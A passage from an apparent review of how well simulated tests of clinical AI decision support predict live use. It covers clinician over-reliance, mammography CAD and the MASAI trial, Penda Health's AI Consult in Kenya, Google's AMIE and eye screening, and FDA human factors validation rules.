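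The lack of consequences can also make clinicians look better, as it may have done in Bihar. In a real hospital, a doctor who rejects an AI's advice may have to write down a reason, repeat a scan or explain the decision to a family if the patient gets worse. In a simulation, rejecting the advice takes one click, which would lead a study to underestimate over-reliance. But approving a dangerous dose in a simulation harms no one, so a tired participant may let through a dose they would have checked carefully for a real patient.

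Researchers can recreate a small part of the burden of disagreeing with the tool in practice by asking participants to write a justification whenever they override it. If participants then override it much less often, that burden probably affects decisions on the ward too.

### Being observed

Most people behave more carefully when they know that someone is judging them. The practitioners in Bihar knew they were being judged during the interviews but not during the actors' visits, which may be why they asked the actors fewer questions. The interviews also lacked a paying client, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

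Boone and colleagues looked for studies that had measured how participants' behaviour changes when they know they are being studied. They found one in which 129 doctors at a conference did not know they were taking part, but its researchers had not repeated the test with doctors who knew. Trainees who tested an AI note-taker for handovers provide some evidence of an effect, as they said they spoke more formally because it was recording them. Clinicians who are being observed most likely check an AI's advice more often than they would when working alone at night, so tests probably understate over-reliance.

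### Spare time

Participants usually have one case in front of them and nothing else to do. The best evidence on the effect of working without interruption comes from a mammography service that began reading images in uninterrupted batches. The share of women recalled fell from 20.1% to 16.2%, with no significant change in how many cancers radiologists found. Boone and colleagues report that the service's researchers attributed the result to fewer disruptions. Other things may also have changed over the same period.

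If interruptions lead to false alarms, a test in a quiet room will make doctors look more accurate than they are on a busy day. But tests can also be tiring. In the laboratory studies that Boone and colleagues reviewed, readers typically read about 50 cases in a session, and they note that researchers often hold these sessions outside working hours. A radiologist reading a fiftieth mammogram in the evening may be more tired than one at work in the morning.

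### Information already gathered

Clinicians usually have less information in image tests than in practice, and this seems to explain part of the laboratory effect. Boone and colleagues describe two specialists who staged cancers less accurately from recorded ultrasound than they had in the clinic. Much of the difference disappeared when the researchers gave them the patients' clinical details. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* reports that, in most studies, providing previous mammograms reduced false alarms without affecting the number of cancers found.

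In a written case, the writer has already asked the questions, examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts. Suppose an AI recommends a drug to which the patient is allergic. The written case may list the allergy among ten facts. In a hospital, it may be in a letter from another clinic, or the patient may not have mentioned it. Doctors will probably catch this mistake more often in the written case.

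The wording of a case can also influence the answer. In the conference experiment, doctors watched recordings of stomach examinations, two of which were identical but came with different, deliberately misleading background information. Only 23% gave the same diagnosis both times. A sentence added to a case for realism could therefore change how often participants accept the AI's advice.

### Volunteers

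People who volunteer for a study of AI may be unusually interested in it or unusually suspicious of it. In the Imperial College simulation, a fifth of the physicians had been involved in AI research. Few studies have data on the doctors who declined to take part, so the size of this problem is mostly unknown.

The larger the share of invited clinicians who agree to take part, the less volunteering can bias the average score. In the larger study by Peabody and colleagues, 144 of the 163 eligible physicians agreed. If the other 19 would have scored 20 points lower, including them would have reduced the average by only 2.3 points. If only a fifth had agreed and the rest would have scored 20 points lower, the average would have been 16 points too high. Readers can make this calculation when researchers report how many clinicians they invited, but not when researchers recruit through an open advertisement,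 because nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it.

### No long experience with the tool

A participant in a simulation uses the tool for the first time and sees perhaps six recommendations, while a doctor on a ward may see thousands. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, there is a 37% chance that a run of 100 will contain no mistakes (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a doctor could easily conclude that checking is a waste of time.

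Experience may also help. A doctor who has used a tool for a year may have learned that it does badly on patients with kidney failure, which a newcomer would be unlikely to know. Short studies can't show which effect is stronger. In the 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, hidden predictions seemed to mislead clinicians new to AI the most, but this is only a weak hint that experience matters.

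### How often advice must be right to break even

Researchers can partly correct for the unrealistic number of planted errors by reweighting their results. The Macquarie students, for example, were right in 60% of cases without advice, 81% with correct advice and 49% with incorrect advice. If p is the share of advice that is correct, the students do equally well with and without the tool when

0.81p + 0.49(1 − p) = 0.60

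This gives p = 0.11 / 0.32, or about 34%. Correct advice helped these students almost twice as much as incorrect advice hurt them, so a tool that is wrong in nearly two-thirds of cases would do no harm on average.

The true break-even point could be very different because the study was small. Within the rough margins of error for the Macquarie results, the gain from correct advice could be as small as 9 points and the loss from incorrect advice as large as 25, which would raise the break-even point to 74%. The calculation also treats every mistake as equally serious, although a missed collapsed lung matters more than an unnecessary second X-ray.

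The most doubtful assumption is that students would respond to each piece of advice in the same way however often the tool was wrong. Half the advice in the experiment was wrong, which gave them good reason to check it. Suppose students with a more reliable tool checked less and scored 85% with correct advice but only 20% with incorrect advice. The break-even point would then be 62%. If the tool were right 95% of the time, their average score would rise from about 79% to about 82%, so a hospital that looked only at averages would see an improvement. But when the tool was wrong, students would get four out of five cases wrong, compared with about half before.

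### How many safe doses doctors would stop

The same reweighting applies to the Imperial College results, because unsafe advice should be rare on a ward. The physicians stopped 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones. If an AI made 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 were unsafe, doctors who behaved the same way would stop about 8 of the unsafe doses and about 287 of the 990 safe ones, so only about one stop in 36 would prevent an unsafe dose.

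This again assumes that behaviour stays the same when errors become rare, which seems unlikely. Doctors who stopped nearly 300 doses would probably notice that most of those doses were reasonable and start to let more through. They could do this without getting worse at telling safe doses from unsafe ones. In the table, that ability stays at its level in the simulation (a d′ of about 1.5), and only how readily doctors stop a dose changes.

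| Share of safe doses stopped | Safe doses stopped, out of 990 | Unsafe doses stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 29%, as in the simulation | 287 | 8 |
| 10% | 99 | 6 |
| 5% | 50 | 4 |
| 1% | 10 | 2 |

If a unit's doctors stopped 5% of safe doses, the unit would probably find the tool much less annoying, but more than half of the dangerous doses would get through. The doctors' ability to tell safe doses from dangerous ones could also change. It could fall if they stop looking closely, or rise if they learn how the tool tends to behave.

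Researchers could measure this by varying the error rate. They could show one group of doctors an unsafe dose after two safe ones, and another group the same dose after 49 safe ones. At about seven minutes per patient, as in the Imperial simulation, each doctor in the second group would need nearly six hours. They would need just over an hour if the cases were on a computer and took about 80 seconds each.

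## Tools tested both in simulation and in live care

A more direct way to judge a test is to compare results for tools that researchers studied both before and after the tools reached patients. A useful test correctly predicts whether a tool helps or harms, by how much, and how it fails. The comparisons below are imperfect because the software, the users or the measured outcome usually changed between the two studies.

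### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. It spread quickly in the United States, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. The Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, the public insurer Medicare was paying for it by 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms.

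The reader study *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* suggests why CAD looked promising. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found only after a screening reported as clear. The radiologists caught 32.2% of the cancers unaided and 42.1% with CAD. They also recalled more healthy women with CAD, 23.9% compared with 16.9% unaided. The software had marked something on 82% of the healthy mammograms, which may help explain the increase.

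The radiologists' d′, which measures how well people separate two kinds of case, was about 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it. So the software had made them more willing to recall women but hardly any better at choosing which ones. The test set also understated how many false alarms would come with each extra cancer caught where cancer is rarer. A quarter of the test cases had cancer, and each extra cancer caught came with two extra false alarms. If four women in 1,000 had cancer, the same rates would produce about 175.

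*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) followed 43 US facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection (CAD). With CAD, recalls of healthy women rose and overall accuracy fell, while the increase in cancers caught could have been due to chance. A 2011 study by the same group again found more recalls and no gain in sensitivity. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared more than 600,000 digital mammograms and also found no benefit from CAD.

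| Study | Change in share of cancers caught (points) | Change in share of healthy women recalled (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader study of 120 mammograms | +9.9 | +7.0 |
| Fenton and colleagues, 2007 | +3.6 (not significant) | +3.0 |
| Lehman and colleagues, 2015 | −2.0 (not significant) | −0.2 |

Both columns of the reader study together could have predicted the 2007 result quite well, at about half the size, but sensitivity alone would have led people to expect far too much. The 2015 result fits less well, but by then clinics had moved from film to digital images, the software had changed, and radiologists may have learned to disregard most of its marks.

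Another reader study, described in Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, came closer to the later results. Stephen Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, six months apart, with and without CAD. Among cancers that appeared within a year, the radiologists caught 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it. But when the software left a visible cancer unmarked, they caught 37.4% of these cancers without CAD and 30.1% with it, apparently because they took the missing mark as reassurance. Lehman and colleagues' findings in practice were compatible with this, since radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it caught fewer cancers when they used it.

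So reader studies could detect the main problems with CAD, but only if researchers reported false alarms and analyzed separately the cancers that the software had missed. The dispute over CAD's value in practice still went on for years. In 2008, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues acknowledged the debate in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* but argued that CAD would become increasingly important.

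### Newer mammography AI and the MASAI trial

Newer mammography software learns from large collections of images and gives each examination a risk score as well as marking suspicious areas. In *Detection of Breast Cancer with Mammography*, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) had 14 radiologists read 240 examinations with and without one such product, Transpara. Sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%, though the rise in specificity could have been due to chance. Unlike with CAD, the radiologists caught more cancers without recalling more healthy women.

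The Swedish MASAI trial used a later version of the same product and randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and its marks showed them suspicious findings. The trial therefore tested a new way of organising the work, while the reader study had tested only the effect of AI on a single reader.

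*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women, a difference well within chance. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

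Standard mammogram reading caught 73.8% of cancers, significantly fewer than AI-supported reading (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The share caught with AI support works out at about 80%, given the interval cancers and the 29% rise in detected cancers that ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites from an earlier analysis. Radiologists also did 44% less screen reading with AI support.

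The reader study correctly predicted a gain and, if anything, underestimated it. But sensitivity somewhat overstates the AI's benefit. By the same calculation, AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, yet only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some were presumably dangerous cancers caught early and others might never have caused harm, but no test on a fixed set of images can distinguish between them.

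Experiments with planted errors would have led people to expect worse results than MASAI's. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the supposed AI was wrong. MASAI doesn't contradict this, since its averages also include every mammogram on which the AI was right. Radiologists in MASAI may have followed many of the AI's mistakes, but the harm from these did not exceed the benefit of its help overall.

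### AI Consult in Kenya

At a clinic in Nairobi, a clinician named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a sound that can indicate a heart defect. A specialist confirmed the defect. Njeri told WNYC that she would have missed the sound on any other day, and she credited AI Consult, a tool that double-checks her work (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*).

Njeri is a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Her employer, Penda Health, runs 16 primary care clinics and built AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads the notes whenever the clinician moves on from a field such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell means optional advice, and a red alert fills the screen until the clinician acknowledges it.

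The evidence from written cases was encouraging but only loosely relevant. In one study, 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands did better with GPT-4o, but they were not clinical officers and did not use AI Consult. A 2025 preprint by Mwaniki and colleagues, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes in Kenya*, compared models with clinicians on local cases. Neither study could show whether a busy clinician would act on a red alert.

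*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines the tool's introduction at 15 of the clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access. For the others, the software ran in "shadow mode", as in a silent trial. The two groups handled about 39,600 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group had written them.

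| Type of error | Relative reduction in the first month | Relative reduction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| History taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

(95% confidence intervals in brackets.)

The later reduction in treatment errors was about seven percentage points, from roughly 57% of visits to 50%. The raters still found many errors, though they agreed with one another only moderately.

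The software changed little between the two columns, apart from fixes to its speed and alert thresholds. The bigger change was in how much Penda encouraged clinicians to use it. At first, clinicians who saw the red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as clinicians whose alerts were hidden. Penda then appointed champions in each clinic, coached people individually and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. Unresolved red alerts fell to about 20% of visits in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. A simulation before launch could have predicted the first month accurately but not the second, or the reverse, depending on how much encouragement its participants got.

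The failures found before launch also differed from those found after it. In testing, Penda's staff found that acknowledging one red alert could set off another, and that clinicians sat waiting for possible warnings until the team added the green tick. After launch, staff discovered only by shadowing clinicians that replies had become slow because so many clinicians were using the system at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. A desk test with one user at a time would probably miss both problems.

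The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult works by pointing out problems in notes, so some of the improvement could be better record-keeping instead of better care. After eight days, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group reported not feeling better, a small difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested the effect on patients in a randomised trial at all 16 clinics. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and 103 clinical officers treated them with or without the tool. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

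After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, while another had 401 control patients and 1,088 AI patients. The result is weak evidence of benefit because it changed direction with adjustment and its confidence interval includes 1, meaning no effect. The trial does make a large effect unlikely, since its estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

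Experts again preferred the AI group's notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. This second study also found a gain in recorded decisions, but the gain for patients was too small or too uncertain to measure. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as death.

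In the same trial, which tested the tool in live care, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs linked to red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%. Clinicians responded to advice in fairly similar ways in experiments. Under-reliance was also the more common error in the pooled experiments by Berger and colleagues, and the partial responses resemble the "negotiating" that Sivaraman and colleagues saw among intensive care clinicians.

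The panel judged 4.2% of the outputs at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, including 1.1% in the worst category. Before the 2025 rollout, Penda audited 100 visits with an earlier version of the tool and found nothing unsafe. The tool versions and rating scales differed, but even if 1.1% of the earlier version's advice had belonged in the worst category, an audit of 100 visits would have had about a one-in-three chance of finding none.

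### AMIE with actors and with patients

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google system that interviews patients by typed chat and suggests diagnoses. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained actors played patients from 159 scenarios and consulted either AMIE or a primary care doctor, without knowing which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 qualities, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), lists 149 scenarios and reports that the 20 doctors came from India and Canada and also had to work by text.

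In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston. One hundred adults with an urgent care appointment chatted with it up to five days beforehand, while a doctor watched on a shared screen, ready to stop the conversation. The clinician who later saw the patient received the transcript. For 98 patients who kept the appointment, three doctors determined the final diagnosis from the records eight weeks later.

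AMIE's list included that diagnosis in 90% of cases and placed it among the first three suggestions in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of diagnoses or the safety of treatment plans. They rated the clinicians' plans more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

AMIE had beaten doctors in the simulation and roughly equalled them in the clinic. This doesn't necessarily mean the simulation overstated AMIE's value, because the conditions were different. The Boston clinicians could examine the patient, read the full medical record and use AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. AMIE also ran on a newer model than in the simulation, and after 50 patients the researchers switched to a faster version because the replies had become slow. It isn't possible to tell from the two results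 how much of AMIE's lead in the simulation depended on making doctors type.

The clinic's reference standard may also have favoured AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement. Clinicians who had read AMIE's list could have leaned towards its diagnoses, which would have inflated AMIE's measured accuracy. AMIE did somewhat better in these cases than in those with a confirming test, but the difference was not significant.

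Doctors who read the transcripts rated AMIE higher in live care than in the simulation, but real patients rated it lower than the actors had, most clearly on trust. Fewer than half of the patients felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest. Actors are poorly placed to judge this because they have no private medical information at stake. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the lower patient ratings may point to a basic limit of simulation.

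No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Supervisors spoke to patients three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had mistaken a past operation for a future one. The study excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or needed emergency care, so it didn't test AMIE on some of the patients for whom a mistake would matter most.

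Other problems were ordinary ones that scripted actors would rarely produce. Two patients wanted help with something other than the reason on their booking. Older patients often typed slowly and had long lists of medicines. In 27% of the surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit.

Google has since moved on to a version that talks by video. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) describes a new simulated test of this version with actors across 100 scenarios. Doctors also used video, which removed the handicap of typing, but the evidence from real patients concerns an older version. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Google Research announced a trial with the healthcare provider Included Health. That trial could provide a stronger live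 comparison.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's eye-screening system checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. After the system had matched specialists on stored photographs, Beede and colleagues observed nurses using it at 11 clinics in Thailand (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, 2020).

The system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to judge. Many clinics had no properly darkened room, and nurses with long queues had little time to retake photographs. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to be referred to a specialist, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong, and the trip could take a day. Slow internet connections delayed results that the software could produce in seconds. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study, knowing that they might have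 to travel.

The accuracy tests were right about the photographs they included, but they didn't cover how nurses would take new ones. They used stored data and didn't involve anyone using the tool, so comparing them with live care reveals little about how well simulation predicts live results. A morning's rehearsal in one clinic, with volunteers and the usual camera and internet connection, would probably have revealed the lighting and internet problems. It might not have revealed the nurses' reluctance, because the volunteers wouldn't have faced a real journey.

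### A direct test of prediction

None of these pairs keeps the tool, the users and the outcome all the same. The acute-care studies described earlier each tested a tool in only one setting. Festor and colleagues tested dosing advice in a simulation suite, and Wilson and colleagues tested kidney-injury alerts on hospital patients. A direct test would have the same clinicians use the same version of a tool in a simulation and then in live care.

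A study could use Penda's shadow mode to test the same tool in simulation and in live care. Researchers would first run the tool for a few weeks without showing clinicians its advice, and have experts judge that advice on a sample of visits. They would turn some of these visits into simulated cases, keeping the tool's actual advice, both right and wrong. Every clinician would work through a set of cases, with the advice shown on some and hidden on others. Before launch, the researchers would publish a prediction of how clinicians would respond in live care. The clinic would then switch the tool on for a random half of clinicians and leave it in shadow mode for the rest.

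The simulation might change how clinicians behave by showing them that the tool makes mistakes. To check this, researchers could postpone the simulation for a random third of the clinicians and compare how the two groups respond to the tool in live care.

The hidden advice is essential in both settings because clinicians will often make the recommended decision anyway. Suppose the study produced these invented figures for how often the final decision matched the advice:

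| Advice | Setting | Shown | Hidden | Effect of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Simulation | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| Right | Live care | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
| Wrong | Simulation | 42% | 12% | 30 points |
| Wrong | Live care | 32% | 12% | 20 points |

The simulation would have overestimated the influence of right advice by 15 points and that of wrong advice by 10. If 4% of the advice were wrong, and each decision that matched right advice counted as a gain and each that matched wrong advice as a loss, the simulation would have predicted a net gain of about 23 decisions per 100, while the net gain in live care would have been about 9.

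To estimate the gap with its uncertainty, researchers could fit the following model separately to right and wrong advice:

log-odds of a match = a + b × shown + c × live + d × (shown × live) + clinician + case

Here "shown" is 1 if the clinician saw the advice and 0 otherwise, and "live" is 1 in live care and 0 in the simulation. The last two terms account for clinicians who generally agree with the tool and cases in which nearly everyone agrees with it. The important number, d, measures how much the effect of the advice changes between simulation and practice. A value near zero with a narrow interval would mean the simulation had predicted the effect in practice well. A wide interval would mean only that the study was too small to tell.

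Wrong advice would be scarce in a live study because researchers could not plant it. At Penda, the typical clinician with AI Consult had 395 visits in 11 weeks, and about 40% of visits began with a red alert. If 4.2% of those alerts were poor, each clinician would see about seven poor ones, and 57 clinicians would see nearly 400. Experts would have to review alerts to find the poor ones, and could expect about 84 in a review of 2,000. That would be enough to estimate how often clinicians followed poor alerts to within about 11 percentage points either way, though the estimate would be somewhat less precise after allowing for clustering.

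Seven wrong recommendations per clinician are far too few to show whether the clinicians who follow wrong advice in a simulation also follow it at work. Suppose clinicians' true rates of following wrong advice averaged 40%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each clinician's rate was the same in both settings. With seven wrong recommendations in each setting, chance would still reduce the observed correlation to about 0.4. With 30 in each, it would be about 0.75, but each clinician would need most of a year to receive that many in live care, and the developer would have to leave the tool unchanged throughout.

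## Simulated-use testing in regulation and in study reports

Regulators already ask the makers of many medical devices to test them in simulated use before sale. Testers look for design faults that could lead a user to harm a patient. A tool can pass such a test without anyone learning how often clinicians would follow its wrong advice.

### A human factors validation test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls the final test of this kind human factors validation. Its guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) sets out the method. The guidance isn't legally binding, and a manufacturer can use another approach that satisfies the law.

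Suppose a company wants to sell a bedside tool that recommends doses of noradrenaline. It first lists everything a user does with the tool and picks out the critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. Entering the patient's weight, reading the dose and refusing a dangerous dose would probably all qualify. The company can find other critical tasks through formative evaluations, which are looser tests of unfinished designs. These are optional, but devices rarely pass validation without one, according to *US HFRD Usability Testing* (2023), a guide from the consultancy Emergo by UL.

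For the validation test, the company recruits people who represent the intended users and has them perform every critical task on the final version of the interface. Its own employees normally can't take part. If dim light, several alarms or interruptions could affect use on a real unit, the company should recreate them. Participants should get the same training as future customers, then wait at least an hour or so before the test, because people forget what they have learned.

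Participants then work without help. They aren't allowed to think aloud, because people don't do that at work. This rules out the method Sivaraman and colleagues used to discover clinicians "negotiating" with AI advice, though a company could use it in a formative evaluation. Observers compare each participant's actions with a definition of success that the company wrote beforehand. They record use errors and also close calls, in which a participant makes a mistake but corrects it before it can do harm.

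Afterwards, an interviewer asks open questions about the device and then goes through each problem the observers saw. These interviews can help explain an error, but they can't replace observation because people often don't notice their own mistakes. In one of FDA's invented examples, users enter a patient's weight in pounds because they can't tell that the device accepts only kilograms. With the noradrenaline tool, that mistake would more than double a dose calculated per kilogram. The company would have to find the part of the interface that caused the error, change it and test it again.

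The FDA prefers design changes to protective measures such as warning screens. It ranks instructions and training last, because users have to remember them. A company that finds serious errors can't respond by promising more training unless it has evidence that the training works. This ranking is a problem for AI advice, because a common safeguard against over-reliance is an instruction to check the output, which falls in the lowest-ranked category.

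### The 2026 revision and the international standard

FDA revised the guidance on 3 August 2026. Research Collective (2026), another consultancy, reports that FDA lists three changes: new definitions, a shorter section on documentation and the removal of a model report outline. None concerns the number of participants. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) also describes the expectations for validation testing as essentially unchanged. The 2016 minimum of 15 participants per distinct user group therefore presumably still applies.

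Two groups are distinct if they perform different tasks or differ in ways that would affect how they use the device. Doctors who choose a dose and nurses who set the pump would count as two groups, so the company would need at least 30 people.

Outside the United States, manufacturers usually follow IEC 62366-1, an international standard for usability engineering. Emergo by UL reports that regulators widely accept it, including the UK's medicines and devices regulator. Its process is similar to FDA's, and FDA's new definitions bring the two closer. The standard calls the final test a summative evaluation, and manufacturers choose and justify the number of participants themselves.

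### What 15 participants can establish

Suppose all 15 doctors complete a critical task without a failure. If each doctor has the same chance p of failing, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁵. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%

This limit is one-sided, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 22%. Even if every participant in the test succeeds, nearly one doctor in five could still get the task wrong. To bring the one-sided limit down to 5%, the company would need 59 participants and no failures, and to bring it down to 1%, it would need 299 and no failures.

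Fifteen people are much better at revealing faults than at measuring them:

| Share of users who would make the error | Chance of seeing it at least once among 15 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

FDA bases its minimum partly on a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, who drew random groups of different sizes from 60 people who had tested the same software. Groups of 15 found about 97% of the known problems on average. This suggests that groups of that size find most common faults, but a fault that affects one user in 500 would probably not have been among the known problems.

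FDA describes validation as mainly qualitative and says its purpose is "not to quantify the frequency of any particular use error". The chance of a use error is very hard to determine in advance, so FDA puts more weight on how much harm the error could do, and it requires an investigation after even one dangerous mistake.

### Accepting wrong advice as a use error

A doctor might misread a recommended dose of 0.047 as 0.47. An interview could trace that error to a faint decimal point, and a clearer display could fix it. Another doctor might correctly read a recommended dose of 0.47 and believe it, although it is far too high for the patient. In that case, there may be nothing on the screen to redesign.

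It is unclear whether accepting wrong advice counts as a use error. Under the 2016 definition, a use error is something the user does or fails to do that differs from what the manufacturer expected, has an unexpected result and could cause harm. Device failure can contribute but must not be the only cause. Approving a dangerous dose seems to fit this definition if the manufacturer expects doctors to catch such doses. But the manufacturer could also treat the wrong dose as a fault in the algorithm and leave it to accuracy testing. Participants in the validation test might then see only correct recommendations, so the test would not measure over-reliance.

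The FDA asks manufacturers to consider rare situations in which a use error could cause serious harm. A wrong recommendation from a usually reliable AI is a clear example, so there is a good case for planting some errors in the test.

Even then, 15 participants would give only a crude estimate of how often doctors accept wrong advice. The physicians in the Imperial College simulation accepted 17% of the unsafe doses. If 15 similar physicians each saw one unsafe dose, there would be a 6% chance that all of them would stop it, which would let the company report a perfect result. More likely, two or three would accept it. If three did, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 4% to 48%.

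That result would justify interviewing the three physicians and changing the tool, but a second test of the same size couldn't show that the change had worked. Even if none of 15 new physicians accepted the dose after the redesign, the drop from three to zero could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). To estimate over-reliance, the company would need many more clinicians, several different errors and a comparison group without advice.

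### When FDA asks for the results

Since 1 August 2026, FDA has used three categories to decide how much human factors information a manufacturer should submit. The transcript of an agency briefing, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), explains them:

| Category | Typical case | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A modified device with no change to its interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling | A conclusion and a short summary |
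| 2 | No critical tasks affected, or a simple and familiar interface with adequate safeguards | Reasons why new validation data are unnecessary |
| 3 | Critical tasks affected, with a complex interface or known use errors, for example | A full report with a validation test |

The categories affect only what the manufacturer sends to FDA. It still has to manage the risks of using the device, whichever category applies.

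The slides for the same briefing, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), give an example relevant to AI. A company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut but doesn't change the interface. The submission falls into category 1, so the company doesn't have to submit new human factors test data.

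This is sensible if the aim is to find design faults, because the screen is the same as before. It is less convincing if the aim is to detect over-reliance. The new algorithm may make fewer mistakes but on different kinds of lesion, so doctors who had learned where the old version failed would look for mistakes in the wrong places. They might also check a more accurate version less. A small reader study using the new version's actual mistakes could reveal both problems, whereas testing the algorithm's accuracy on stored images would reveal neither.

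### Decision support that FDA does not review as a device

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so it needs no FDA review before sale. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* (2026) sets out the criteria, and software has to meet all four:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns from equipment such as monitors.
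2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A tool that reads chest X-rays fails the first criterion, so it is a device. A chatbot that reads a doctor's typed notes and lists possible diagnoses with its reasons could meet all four.

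FDA loosened its interpretation in January 2026. Software that gives a single specific recommendation would normally fail the third criterion. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA also removed a discussion of automation bias from its explanation of the third criterion.

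Automation bias still matters under the fourth criterion. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* (2026), FDA regards software for urgent decisions as more likely to be a device, because a clinician in a hurry has less time to consider other information. A tool that advises on a patient in shock is therefore more likely to need FDA review than one that suggests diagnoses before a routine appointment. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026) expect more AI decision support to reach clinicians without FDA review.

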